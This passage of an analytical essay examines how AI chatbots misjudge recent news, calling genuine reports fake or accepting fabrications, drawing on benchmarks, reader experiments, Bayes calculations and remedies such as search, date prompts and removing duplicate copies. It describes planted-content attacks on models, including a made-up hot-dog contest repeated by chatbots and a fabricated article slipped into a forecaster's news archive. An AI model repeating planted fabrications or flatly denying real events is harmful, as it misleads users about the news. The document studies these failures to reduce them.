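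| Model | Match with truth, older claims | Match with truth, newer claims | "Unknown", older claims | "Unknown", newer claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.47 | 0.29 | 5.6% | 9.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.41 | −0.02 | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.09 | 8.3% | 19.3% |
| Moonshot-V1 | 0.38 | 0.18 | 6.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | −0.07 | 8.3% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 10.8% | 29.3% |
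| Qwen-Plus | 0.30 | 0.04 | 11.1% | 20.5% |

All seven models did worse on the newer claims and answered "unknown" more often, but not nearly often enough. GPT-4o called 71 per cent of these claims true or false, even though its verdicts were no more accurate than guessing.

The benchmark gave models little reason to answer "unknown". Its prompt allowed that answer only if no evidence was available, and Yang and colleagues count a lower share of "unknown" answers as better, even on claims that a model without search can't check.

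A low score could mean that a model rejected true claims, accepted false ones or did both. The scores also don't isolate the effect of the cutoff, because the newer claims may have been harder. But they show that older models often gave verdicts on recent claims they had no good way to judge, even when the prompt offered an alternative.

Yang and colleagues also gave two of the models web search. GPT-4o corrected 53 per cent of its errors and Moonshot-V1 corrected 60 per cent. To save money, they reran only the claims that the models had first got wrong, so the results don't show how many correct answers search might have made wrong.

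*LiveFact* is a better test of whether models withhold judgement when they should. It contains 4,392 claims about news events from November 2025. In one version, the models see only evidence from at least three days before the event. Human reviewers decided that this evidence was not enough to settle 84 per cent of the claims, so the right answer for those claims was "Ambiguous".

GPT-5.2 correctly labelled 81 per cent of all the claims and GPT-5.1 68 per cent. Llama 3.3 70B scored only 24 per cent because it repeatedly chose "Real" or "Fake" without enough evidence, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 79 per cent. A larger model is therefore not necessarily better at withholding judgement. A model that always answered "Ambiguous" would have scored 84 per cent, so high scores should also be treated with some caution.

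Lai found that GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged up to a fifth of genuine articles when it had to choose between real and fake. The model's result on *LiveFact* suggests that it might have withheld judgement on some of them if given a third option. But *LiveFact* also gives models evidence to assess, so only repeating Lai's test with the extra option could confirm this.

### Does it matter who published it?

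Lai gave the models only the text of each article, and Zhang and Stadie's fabrication prompt did not name the outlet either. In ordinary use, a chatbot often has the report's source, which could make it more or less likely to call the report fabricated.

*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text have learned to treat some news outlets as more credible than others. Their preferences correlate imperfectly with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, and those ratings are contested. The study covers only eight outlets and uses artificial examples, so its results can't show how much a familiar name would reduce how often models call real articles fake. The paper warns that someone could exploit this trust to make false content look credible or to discredit genuine content.

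The supposed author's nationality can also matter. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) asked four models to rate how far they agreed with political statements. The same text was presented with no author or attributed to "a person", "a person from China" or "a person from the USA". Attributing a statement to a person from China lowered the models' agreement, most sharply for the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner.

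*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an extreme case from that study. One statement in favour of Taiwan's independence received 85 per cent agreement when no author was named and none when it was attributed to a person from China. The model's stated reason was that a Chinese person would be expected to share the Chinese government's position. The rating apparently fell because the statement didn't fit its supposed author.

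A model can disagree with a quotation and still judge it genuine. But if models treat a mismatch between speaker and statement as a sign that something is wrong, they may also doubt genuine reports of people saying unexpected things, such as a politician breaking with their own party, which is news because it is unexpected. Researchers could test this by showing models genuine quotations, some expected and some unexpected, and comparing how often they flag each kind as fake.

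None of these studies measures how the false-flag rate varies between languages. *LiveFact* relies mainly on English-language sources, *Brand-as-Memory* concentrates on English, and Lai leaves other languages as an open question. Models may well call genuine news fake more often in languages that make up less of their training data, because more of the names and events would be unfamiliar. But they might also have learned less about what fake news looks like in those languages, which could lower the rate.

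## What does a wrong "fake" label cost, and when is doubt right?

A wrong "fake" label does harm when readers believe it, and experiments suggest that many do. If readers ignored these labels, flagging nearly half of the genuine news would be little more than a nuisance. But readers also believe invented stories that chatbots pass on, so a model that never doubted anything would do harm too. Which error matters more depends on how much harm each one does and on how much invented material the model is given.

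### True headlines that ChatGPT called false

The most direct experiment used an older model, ChatGPT 3.5, which had no web search. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) took 40 headlines about US politics, half of them true, and asked ChatGPT whether each claim was likely to be true. They then showed the headlines to 2,159 Americans. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it on social media. Within both groups, some people saw only the headlines, some also saw ChatGPT's answers, some could click to reveal those answers, and some saw fact checks written by humans.

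| | ChatGPT said true | ChatGPT said false | ChatGPT was unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| 20 false headlines | 0 | 18 | 2 |

ChatGPT identified most of the false headlines but confirmed only three of the true ones. DeVerna and colleagues think this may be partly because the false headlines were older and so more likely to be in the model's training data. They call the difficulty with new events the "breaking news problem".

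When ChatGPT called a true headline false, belief in it was 12.75 percentage points lower than among people who saw no fact check. The researchers report no significant effect on people's willingness to share those headlines. When ChatGPT correctly confirmed a true headline, willingness to share it rose by 11 points.

Overall, ChatGPT's answers didn't help people tell true headlines from false ones. The researchers measured this by taking the share of true headlines that people believed and subtracting the share of false ones they believed. ChatGPT's answers lowered this difference by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance. Human fact checks raised it by 18 points, mostly because people believed more of the true headlines. But the comparison favors the human fact checks, which were always right and commented on the publisher's reputation. The people who read them also took part a year later.

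The drop in belief was measured with only four headlines and a model that OpenAI replaced long ago. By itself, it would be weak evidence about how people respond to chatbots today.

### The same effect with a newer model

*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports the closest newer test, two experiments with 705 Americans in total. Each participant rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked a chatbot about each one, and then rated their trust again. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with live web search and had to begin with a verdict of "True", "False" or "Unverifiable". The researchers gave it either left-leaning or right-leaning sources and views, but this made little difference to how far people followed it.

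The chatbot labelled between 80 and 91 per cent of the true headlines correctly, compared with ChatGPT's 15 per cent in 2023. Its task was easier than judging this morning's news, because the headlines were up to six months old and it had to cite a fact-checking website where it could.

This table gives the average change in trust after the conversation, with the first experiment before the slash and the second after it.

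| Chatbot's verdict | True headlines | False headlines |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | +0.93 / +1.09 | +0.45 / +0.27 |
| "False" | −0.96 / −1.02 | −0.78 / −0.85 |
| "Unverifiable" | −0.63 / +0.19 | −0.49 / −0.66 |

A wrong "False" lowered trust in a true headline by about one point, slightly more than a correct "False" lowered trust in a false one. The difference may be because true headlines started with more trust to lose, but readers were not good at spotting the chatbot's mistakes. For a single political headline, a wrong "False" was more damaging than a wrong "True" when measured by trust, which it moved two to four times as far.

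No group rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change may come from answering again. But answering again can't explain why trust in true headlines rose by a point after one verdict and fell by a point after another. He and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which mistaken warning labels reduced trust in accurate content, which researchers call the "tainted truth effect". Nobody has exactly repeated the 2023 experiment in this work, but its main finding about false flags holds up well.

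*@Grok Is This True?* counted 1.67 million English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and Perplexity on the social network X between February and September 2025. In 13.6 per cent of cases where both chatbots rated the same post, one called it true and the other false, so at least one was wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact checks changed beliefs about as much as professional ones had in earlier studies.

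### Convincing people that they were fooled

When a chatbot calls a real story fake, users may lose trust in the newspaper that reported it or the friend who sent it, as well as in the story itself. Perplexity, for example, told Wired's editor that any sensational claims about Maduro probably came from misinformation. The Tow Center argues in CJR that confident mistakes like this "risk persuading users that they have been manipulated".

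This is an argument, and the Tow Center did not measure the effect. DeVerna and colleagues asked about belief and sharing, and He and colleagues asked about trust in the headline. Neither group asked whether people felt deceived or what they now thought of the source. Researchers could easily add these questions and compare responses to "This is false" and "This is false, and you may have seen misinformation".

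Published complaints can't settle how much harm a wrong "fake" label does. The blogger who argued with ChatGPT about Maduro in April had eight sources and never accepted its denial. Someone who believed the denial would have had no reason to write about it, so the people the Tow Center worries about are the least likely to appear in anecdotes.

### A hot-dog champion and a Ryanair window

The best argument for suspicion is that chatbots are easy to fool. In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain wrote a post called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his own website. It ranked him first in a South Dakota contest that never took place. He says in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact within 24 hours. OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog*, an entry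 in a database of AI incidents, reports that Google's Gemini repeated it too, though the entry's summary is AI-generated.

Germain also invented traffic police famous for hula-hooping. During the interview, his host searched Google for them, and the AI summary at the top of the results described a Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland who used hoops to direct traffic.

The models had no record of these events or of Maduro's capture. They accepted these events anyway, presumably because a hot-dog contest contradicts nothing that a model has learned. This is a problem because an attacker can choose a claim that nothing contradicts, while news often reports a change that conflicts with what a model learned.

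The hot dog example was harmless, but Germain found companies using the same trick for medical products and financial advice. Searching more thoroughly isn't a complete defence. When Zhang and Stadie planted a fabricated article in a news archive, a forecaster that searched once found it in 17 per cent of runs, while the AIA Forecaster, which uses ten searching copies of a model, found it in 88 per cent.

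Counting the pages that mention a claim doesn't help much if they all go back to the same source. A Business Insider reporter tried to take Germain's title with her own invented contest and failed. Germain says this was because more pages mentioned his claim, including his own BBC article, which said it was untrue.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on false claims already circulating. From February 2026, its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim they were checking, once before publishing their article and once after. In five months they recorded 39 major errors. Most of the models they asked said an AI-generated picture of a cabin window on a damaged Ryanair flight was real. ChatGPT mistook a video game clip for footage of Israel's missile defences.

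The chatbots also rejected some things that were real or true. Gemini 3.1 Pro called genuine footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates AI-generated. Grok wrongly attributed a quotation to Zohran Mamdani, corrected this after Full Fact published its article, and then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. The same systems were too trusting and too suspicious within one trial, so a general instruction to be more sceptical would not have fixed both problems.

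Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked, so we can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors. Its questions also came from claims that fact-checkers had picked out as doubtful, and a model that called everything fake would have done well on most of them. OpenAI objected that the test used its developer service and links to social media posts instead of the original files. Google said that the Gemini models were out of date and that its consumer website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. But Google ran the retest after Full Fact had contacted it, so the retest is weak evidence of what the website would have told a user before then.

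### Fake photographs of a real capture

On the morning of Maduro's capture, some suspicion was justified. Pictures of him between two American drug agents spread soon after Trump announced the capture, according to *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated*, from the EBU, the alliance of European public broadcasters. The most popular one looked like a photograph of a television screen, which makes signs of AI harder to detect. In a cleaner copy, fact-checkers found traces of SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI tools. They also found the watermark in every picture in one Instagram slideshow.

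Trump later published a photograph of Maduro in a grey tracksuit on board an American warship. In the fakes he wears something else.

A user who uploaded one of the fakes that morning and asked "Is this real?" needed to know both that the picture was fake and that the capture had happened. A chatbot that gave a single verdict would have been wrong about one of them. Calling the event false because the picture is fake is another form of the appeal to ignorance, since people also forge pictures of real events.

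The watermark is also a better reason for doubt than any the chatbots gave when they denied the news, because it is evidence about the picture itself and is equally good whether or not the model has heard of the event. Gemini 3 had no such evidence when it told Karpathy that it had found "dead giveaways" in genuine images.

### What a flag is worth

How much should a reader believe a chatbot that says an article is fabricated? Bayes' rule gives the answer. In words, take all the items that the model would flag, and ask what share of them is fabricated. In symbols, with F for fabricated and G for genuine:

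P(F | flag) = P(flag | F) × P(F) ÷ [P(flag | F) × P(F) + P(flag | G) × P(G)]

P(F) is the base rate of fabricated items, P(flag | F) is the share of fabricated items that the model flags, and P(flag | G) is the false-flag rate, the share of genuine items that it flags. The four models that Zhang and Stadie tested flagged 97.9 per cent of fabricated passages and 45.7 per cent of genuine ones when their results were pooled.

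If 1 per cent of 10,000 items were fabricated, the models would flag 98 of the 100 fabricated items and 4,524 of the 9,900 genuine ones. Only 98 of those 4,622 flags, or about 2 per cent, would be correct. If 20 per cent were fabricated, 1,958 of 5,614 flags would be correct, or about 35 per cent.

| Share of items fabricated | Chance that a flagged item is fabricated | Chance that an unflagged item is fabricated |
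|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 0.3% | 0.006% |
| 1% | 2% | 0.04% |
| 20% | 35% | 1% |
| 50% | 68% | 4% |

A flag from these models roughly doubles the odds that an item is fabricated (97.9 divided by 45.7 is about 2.1). The flag is more likely right than wrong only if at least 32 per cent of the items are fabricated. The absence of a flag is much stronger evidence, because it divides the odds of fabrication by about 26. A user could therefore learn more from "this looks genuine" than from "this looks fake", though most people would probably assume the opposite.

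That reassurance applies only to wholly invented articles. The models could barely detect when one fact in a genuine article had been changed, so readers can't use a flag, or the lack of one, to judge whether an article has been altered in this way.

These numbers all come from one prompt and one set of financial passages, and they pool models that behave very differently. At a base rate of 20 per cent, a flag from GLM-5.3 Flash would be right 54 per cent of the time and one from Claude Sonnet 5 only 27 per cent. Under other conditions, a flag might be far more reliable. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, flagged at most 1.5 per cent of Lai's genuine celebrity stories. Even if it caught only half of the fakes, its flags would be right a quarter of the time at a base rate of 1 per cent. When fakes are rare, a low false-flag rate matters much more than catching every fake.

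### How much of the news is invented?

Estimates of how common false content is vary widely because researchers count different things. A 2020 paper in Science Advances estimated that outright fake news made up 0.15 per cent of Americans' daily media consumption, according to an article from the Pulitzer Center. PPC Land's *TikTok leads platforms in misinformation exposure, new EU study reveals* reports on a project that assessed posts in France, Poland, Slovakia and Spain. It found that about 20 per cent of TikTok posts on subjects such as health, migration and the war in Ukraine, weighted by how many people saw them, were false or misleading. The organisation that led the project found consistent results when it measured again in October 2025, according to Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*.

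The TikTok figure covers "misleading" posts, including those that put true facts in a false setting, but the models' 97.9 per cent catch rate applies only to invented events. It would therefore be a mistake to put the TikTok figure straight into the formula and conclude that 35 per cent of flags on TikTok posts are right.

We need to know how much of what people bring to chatbots is fabricated, but none of these studies measures it. People may ask mainly about stories that seem suspicious, which would raise the share. But in the 2023 experiment, participants who could choose when to see ChatGPT's fact check opened it about as often for true headlines as for false ones.

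For ordinary news, the low estimate means that readily doubting articles seems to cause more errors than it prevents. If ten of 1,000 articles are fabricated, a reader who believes everything is wrong ten times, while a reader who follows the pooled models' flags will probably catch all ten but reject about 452 genuine articles. Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022), in *Research note*, make a similar argument about the public as a whole. In their simulation, people gain by accepting reliable information and lose by accepting misinformation. Because misinformation is so rare, getting people to accept more reliable news improves the overall result much more than getting them to reject more fakes.

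### Stakes count on both sides

The obvious reply is that one fabrication can do more damage than hundreds of needless doubts. This is sometimes true, and we can say how much worse it would have to be. Let p be the chance that an item is fabricated, m the cost of accepting a fabrication and f the cost of rejecting a genuine item. Accepting the item costs p × m on average, and rejecting it costs (1 − p) × f. Rejection is therefore the cheaper choice only when

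m ÷ f > (1 − p) ÷ p

If 1 per cent of items are fabricated, rejecting a flagged item is justified only if accepting a fabrication is at least about 46 times as bad as rejecting a genuine report. If 20 per cent are fabricated, it need only be about twice as bad. An organisation that deals with forged press releases every day can therefore reasonably be stricter than someone reading the morning paper.

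When the stakes are high, calling real news fake can do as much harm as accepting fake news, but people who cite the stakes to defend suspicion usually consider only the second harm. Suppose a user pastes in a notice that a manufacturer has recalled their heart medicine. If the notice is fake and the chatbot accepts it, the user may stop taking a drug they need. If it is genuine and the chatbot calls it fake, they may go on taking contaminated tablets. Both harms are serious, so the ratio between them may be close to 1 and gives little reason to prefer either answer. The stakes do justify a search or a call to a pharmacist, because the chance of avoiding either mistake is worth much more than the minute it takes.

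### When each answer is reasonable

A chatbot can reasonably accept a story once a search has found several independent reports of it, as happened with Gemini's answer about Maduro. It can also accept a story without searching when little depends on the answer and fakes are rare. For example, it can explain the offside rule in a match report without first warning the user about sources.

When a model can't check a pasted article, it should usually attribute the claims to the article. If it can search and the user may act on a claim, it should search first.

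A model is right to withhold judgement when a user asks directly whether something is true and it has no way to find out. If the user asks "Did Ruth Okafor really win?" and search is off, replying "the article says so" doesn't answer the question. The model should say that it can't tell and suggest where the user could find out.

A chatbot should call a claim fake only if it has evidence against it, such as a thorough search that found nothing, an AI watermark in a picture, or a conflict with the model's reliable knowledge of the years before its cutoff. The model has no such evidence against Okafor's election. A high base rate of fabrication isn't enough, because even if half of all pasted articles were fabricated, the chance that this one was fake would be only one in two without other evidence.

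The hot-dog contest is a harder case. A model that searched for it would have found Germain's page and perhaps a few copies. The lack of other coverage is some evidence against a contest that was supposedly "very popular" among technology journalists, but small contests often go unreported, so flatly denying that it happened would have been a lucky guess. The answer "The only source is a page by the man who says he won" would have been accurate and sufficient for most readers.

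### Is "I can't confirm that" any use?

A chatbot could avoid both errors by withholding judgement about everything, but it would then be useless for verification. If it gives the same answer to genuine and fabricated items, that answer doesn't change the odds that an item is genuine.

How useful withheld judgement looks depends heavily on how people score it. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reused the 2023 data and, like the original researchers, counted "unsure" as a wrong answer, which put ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 per cent, hardly better than chance. When ChatGPT did give a definite answer, it was right about 21 of 25 headlines, or 84 per cent. That figure is too generous a measure, because a model can raise it by answering only the easy questions. But the 52 per cent figure treats admitting ignorance as no better than misleading somebody.

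Withholding judgement can also affect what people believe. In the 2023 experiment, when ChatGPT was unsure about a false headline, belief in it rose by 9 points and willingness to share it by 10. In both experiments by He and colleagues, the label "Unverifiable" instead lowered trust in false headlines. For true headlines, it lowered trust in one experiment and raised it in the other, and not all of these changes were significant.

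The wording may explain the conflict. ChatGPT often wrote something like "It is possible that", then said it had no information, and a reader could take that as mild support. The newer chatbot wrote "Unverifiable" after searching the web, which sounds as though it had looked for evidence and found none. If this is right, a chatbot should make clear whether it means "I haven't been able to check" or "I checked and found nothing", because the two are very different messages. The 2023 result comes from only two headlines, though, so the conflict may be noise.

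The stronger reply to the objection is that a model can withhold judgement and still report what the article says. It can say, "The article reports that Okafor won with 52 per cent and wants to revive the tram line. I can't check this, but the city's election office will have the result." This gives the user nearly everything they would have got if the model had accepted the article. They can plan around the tram or look up the vote.

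Attribution helps only if it tells the reader something about the source. "According to online reports, Germain is the champion" would have been technically correct but misleading. A link is a poor substitute for saying whose page it is because, as Germain points out, people seldom click. Readers may also skip over "according to" and believe the rest. Neither of the experiments on readers compared attributed answers with unattributed ones, so we don't know how much attribution protects readers.

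Attribution is also not enough when a program has to act on an article. A system that forecasts share prices has to produce a number even if it can't tell whether Disney was fined $2.5 billion. It should weight the article by the probability that it is genuine, rather than using it in full or ignoring it. If the fine would lower the forecast by 4 per cent and the article has a 75 per cent chance of being genuine, the forecast should drop by 3 per cent.

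## What reduces false flags, and at what price?

A model that accepted everything it read would never call real news fake, but it would also miss every fabrication, so we have to judge each remedy by both kinds of error. Making a model less suspicious across the board reduces false flags but lets more fabrications through, while giving it better evidence can reduce both errors. Lai's expert-role prompt and Zhang and Stadie's automatic filter both had mixed results.

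### Dates and rules in the system prompt

A language model has no clock, so it has the current date only if its context includes it. In *Importance of time information in Gemini and current time handling* (2025), the developer tanaikech reported that Gemini gave the right date in the Gemini app, but not in Google AI Studio, a website for developers, or in a Python program. The explanation Gemini generated was that the app included the date with each request. If a developer builds a news assistant on Gemini without adding the date, the model has to infer the year from its training data.

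Putting the date in the prompt won't prevent denials by itself. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a model can repeat the date in its prompt and still write about that year as the future, and Gemini 3 treated the date in its prompt as a sign of a test. Tabbit's *Google官方 结构化提示与Agent系统指令* reproduces two more lines that it attributes to Google. One states the model's cutoff, January 2025. The other tells the model to use the current year in search queries and ends "Remember it is 2026 this year." Developers had shared the same advice for Gemini 3 Flash with the year given as 2025, and anyone still using that version is giving the model the wrong year.

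Anthropic's published rules are more detailed. Under the 9 November 2026 version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the model should give its latest information about current officeholders, add that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search. It should mention its cutoff only when relevant. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024) already included part of this approach in July 2024, instructing Claude to answer as a well-informed person from August 2023 would if talking to someone from the present.

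Naming officeholders is a good idea because it identifies beliefs that can become outdated, and the results of Ahmed and colleagues suggest that models are bad at identifying such beliefs on their own. A model that follows Anthropic's rule would answer a question about Harlan Bay with "Brandt was mayor as of May, but that may have changed."

The same rule makes the model treat hoaxes and real events alike. If somebody invents a resignation in October and a user asks about it, Claude without search should neither confirm nor deny it. This is the right answer for a model with no evidence, but it won't warn the user that the story is false. Anthropic doesn't publish its prompts for chats with search on, so we don't know what it tells Claude to do when search results contradict its training. Gemini 3 went wrong in that situation.

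Google Cloud suggests a blunter instruction for developers whose model keeps falling back on its training data: state that the supplied text is the only source of truth. A model that followed this instruction would never call the Harlan Bay article fake, but it would repeat an invented article just as readily. Google Cloud also suggests telling the model to treat any fact missing from the text as "completely untruthful". If a user asks whether Okafor has appointed a deputy and the article doesn't mention one, this wording could lead the model to deny the appointment, repeating the appeal to ignorance, although another sentence in the instruction asks it to reply that the information isn't available. For news, I expect "answer from the article and attribute its claims to it" would be safer, but neither company offers a test of such wordings.

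### Telling the model what happened

An operator can also put the news itself into the system prompt. According to Willison, Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 stated that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025, because the model would otherwise deny it. He attributes the denial to the model's training cutoff combined with what it had learned about Trump's false claim to have won the 2020 election, though Anthropic says the training data for both Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 ends in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. Willison notes that Anthropic removed the line in version 4.7, which had newer data.

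Besides its notice about export controls, the Opus 5 prompt lists Anthropic's current products, which gives the model some names it would otherwise have no record of. These notices go stale quickly. On 30 October the list included Claude Fable 5.1, and ten days later Anthropic had replaced it with Fable 5.2. A true notice leads the model to miss few fabrications, because it covers one event and doesn't make the model more trusting in general. But Anthropic can't write a notice for every event a user might mention, such as a town getting a new mayor.

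Professional fact-checks could give a model more ready-made context, but they mostly cover false claims. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims from 236 organisations. The fact-checkers had rated 76.3 per cent of them false and only 4.3 per cent true. Fact-checkers spend their time on doubtful claims, so a model with access to their work will find many reasons to reject a story and few to accept one. Most genuine news, including nearly every local election, will never have a fact-check. If the model treats the lack of one as suspicious, access to fact-checks could make it flag more real news.

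Fact-checks also tend to arrive after a claim has spread, as Guo and colleagues point out. The chatbot that He and colleagues tested used fact-checks and did well on older headlines, but the experiment had no version without fact-checks, so we can't tell how much they helped.

### Searching whenever the answer may have changed

Search is the best-supported remedy for denials that stem from old data, judging by the repeat of Wired's question about Maduro and the tests by Yang and colleagues. However, it is hard to get the model to search in time. Developers could have it search whenever a question involves something that can change, such as who holds an office, what the law is or which version of a product is current. That rule would have triggered a search for Wired's question, which was about a serving president, without the model having to detect that it had no record of the invasion.

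Anthropic may have moved in this direction. elvec1o's *Claude Opus 4.7 — System Prompt Diff*, an unofficial comparison of two Anthropic prompts, shows that by April 2026 Claude's behaviour instructions began with a section named "search_first". The name suggests an emphasis on searching, but it doesn't show how often the model searches.

Gemini 3.5 Flash has a January 2025 cutoff, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5* recommends search for anything more recent, but it also explains how to reduce tool calls, which include searches. Google says that higher thinking levels encourage the model to use more tools "to explore and verify", and it has lowered the default level from high to medium, partly to make answers faster and cheaper. If developers still see too many calls, Google suggests giving the model a fixed budget of them. This advice is sensible for a coding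 assistant, but a news assistant with a small budget may save money by skipping the one search that would have turned up reports of the raid.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that users ask 1,000 questions, of which 300 concern things that can change, and 20 of those concern things that have changed since the cutoff. A routing system searches for 100 of the 300 and misses 5 of the 20. Searching for all 300 would take 200 extra searches and prevent at most 5 outdated answers, or at least 40 extra searches for each one prevented. That may be too many for football transfers, but it is clearly worth it for drug recalls.

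More searching also brings in more planted material, as Zhang and Stadie found with their forecasters. And search can't help a model that dismisses the results as simulated.

### One story in thirty newspapers

Many outlets print the same text, which weakens the usual advice to accept a story once several outlets have reported it. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles for near-identical text and linked 18.9 per cent of them to a copy in another outlet. In a sample of 150 matching pairs, the most common reasons were that both outlets had run the same news-agency story (52 pairs) or had the same owner (40 pairs).

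The researchers then tested whether language models count copies of a report as separate confirmations. They gave four models 80 false claims about invented people, with reports from invented outlets, and asked whether each claim was true or false. Because the people were invented, the models had almost no evidence except the reports.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies, with a note that they are one source | Three different wordings |
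|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% | 34% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% | 100% |

*Share of false claims accepted as true*

Llama and phi4 treated copies of a story as confirmation, and the note that all three were reprints of one wire story made no significant difference. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none of the claims and answered "False" to 90 per cent of them instead of withholding judgement. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the note must have stopped Gemini from accepting true claims as well. Having only one source is no evidence that a story is false, since a news agency's genuine scoop also has only one source for its first hour.

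Adding "Unsure" as a third answer fixed this. Gemini Pro chose it for every claim that came with the note. For a single report without the note, it answered "Unsure" 89 per cent of the time and never "False". Phi4 chose "Unsure" for about two-thirds of single reports and also never answered "False". All these claims were false, but the models had no way to tell them from true ones, so I expect similar results for true claims. This is the most direct evidence that a third answer can prevent denials. The option is also easy to add, though it did little to stop copied lies. After three copies, phi4 still called 96 per cent of the false claims true.

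Models find it harder to accept reports that contradict what they know. Metales and colleagues tested 80 claims that were legitimate updates of known facts in their simulated world, much like Okafor replacing Brandt. Without a report, the models accepted 5 or 6 per cent of these. Three differently worded reports from different outlets raised this to 28 per cent for phi4, 41 per cent for Gemini Pro and 53 per cent for Gemini Flash. The models could answer only "True" or "False" and didn't know the outlets, so they might accept real news more often. But the same three reports raised acceptance of lies about known facts to 25, 31 and 51 per cent respectively, which suggests that extra reports mostly made the models more trusting and hardly helped them tell an update from a lie.

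A developer can instead remove the copies before the model sees them. When the researchers showed each model only one report from each group of copies in a simulated news stream, the share of copied lies accepted fell by between 10 and 24 percentage points, and the share of truths accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average. They also tested claims inserted into 15,084 real articles. In that test, Phi4's acceptance of copied lies fell from around 60 per cent to 9 per cent, and its acceptance of truths fell by 2.4 points. Llama's acceptance of copied lies fell by a similar amount, to 7 per cent, but its acceptance of truths fell by 10 points. The models had evidently accepted some genuine stories because they were repeated.

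Removing copies therefore makes a chatbot miss fewer fabrications but reject slightly more true claims. It belongs in a chatbot that can answer "only one source reports this so far", because that chatbot doesn't have to call a true claim false when it can't accept it.

An attacker can also disguise the copies. The text-matching software linked 92 per cent of lightly edited reprints to their originals, but it linked none of the 200 articles after a language model had reworded them. A check for names that appear in one report but not in an earlier one caught most of these rewrites, but recognised only 17 per cent of the real articles that drew on a shared source. Outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other still look independent, which the researchers call an open problem.

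### A guide to how misinformation persuades

For some claims, a search would find no evidence yet. Guo and colleagues tried to improve a model's judgement of such claims without telling it anything about the events. They sorted the persuasion strategies in their fact-checked claims into 13 groups, such as appeals to authority, appeals to fear and conspiracy theories. They then wrote the model a briefing on how common each group is and which groups tend to appear together.

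They tested it on GPT-4o-mini, a small model with a training cutoff of October 2023, using claims about eight events after that date. Another model, GPT-4o, wrote 240 false claims, and the researchers compiled 40 true ones from news outlets and official sources. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini one claim at a time, with no other context, and had it rate how believable the claim was from 1 to 7 while playing one of 50 simulated American adults. They then compared the average ratings of true and false claims.

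| Briefing | True claims rated higher by |
|---|---|
| None | 0.77 points |
| "Is this claim accurate?" | 0.77 points |
| Reminder that persuasion is not proof of falsehood | 1.00 point |
| Persuasion strategies | 1.61 points |
| Persuasion strategies and the reminder | 2.06 points |

With the full briefing, the model's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69, while its average rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63. The gain was slightly larger for claims on which the model had reported no factual basis, which matter most for recent news. Only asking the model to think about accuracy did not help, presumably because it had no relevant facts to think about.

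Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, needed the reminder to benefit from the strategies. When it learned them without the reminder, its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, and its average rating of false claims did not fall. Genuine news quotes authorities and reports frightening events, so a model that treats those as warning signs will doubt real reports. With the reminder, Gemini's ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false claims fell.

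The experiment has some weaknesses. A language model wrote all the false claims, and people chose the true ones, so the briefing may have worked partly by helping the models notice machine-written propaganda. The claims were about 18 words long, and only 40 were true. The experiment also measured ratings, not how often a chatbot would call a claim fake, and 4.69 is not far above the middle of the scale. The fakes that Zhang and Stadie planted resembled ordinary financial journalism, so I doubt a guide to emotional appeals and conspiracy theories would do much to help models detect them.

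The same briefing had less effect on people. Among 749 Americans, it widened the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones by 0.23 points, which could be chance, though the gain was 0.42 points on unfamiliar claims. Their belief in true claims did not change. The briefing can also help attackers, because GPT-4o wrote somewhat more believable falsehoods when it had it. Briefing the simulated readers more than cancelled that advantage.

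### Training a model to expect change

Prompts and searches work around a tendency that developers might remove in training. They would teach the model that its information stops at some point, that people will use it for months or years afterwards, and that news from that period will look strange. One commenter on Gemini's February traces compared the model's situation to coming back after many months in a cave, and suggested explaining it in a document for the model to learn from. The commenter also suggested training small sets of add-on weights for different periods, so that the developer could swap in a new set each month.

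A developer would also have suitable training material. By the time Gemini 3 Pro came out, Google could have collected ten months of genuine articles the model had never seen. It could have mixed these with invented articles and rewarded the model for attributing claims or withholding judgement when it had no evidence. This would correct a flaw in training on false premises, where every unfamiliar premise is invented. The invented articles are still needed because a model trained only on genuine ones could learn to accept every claim.

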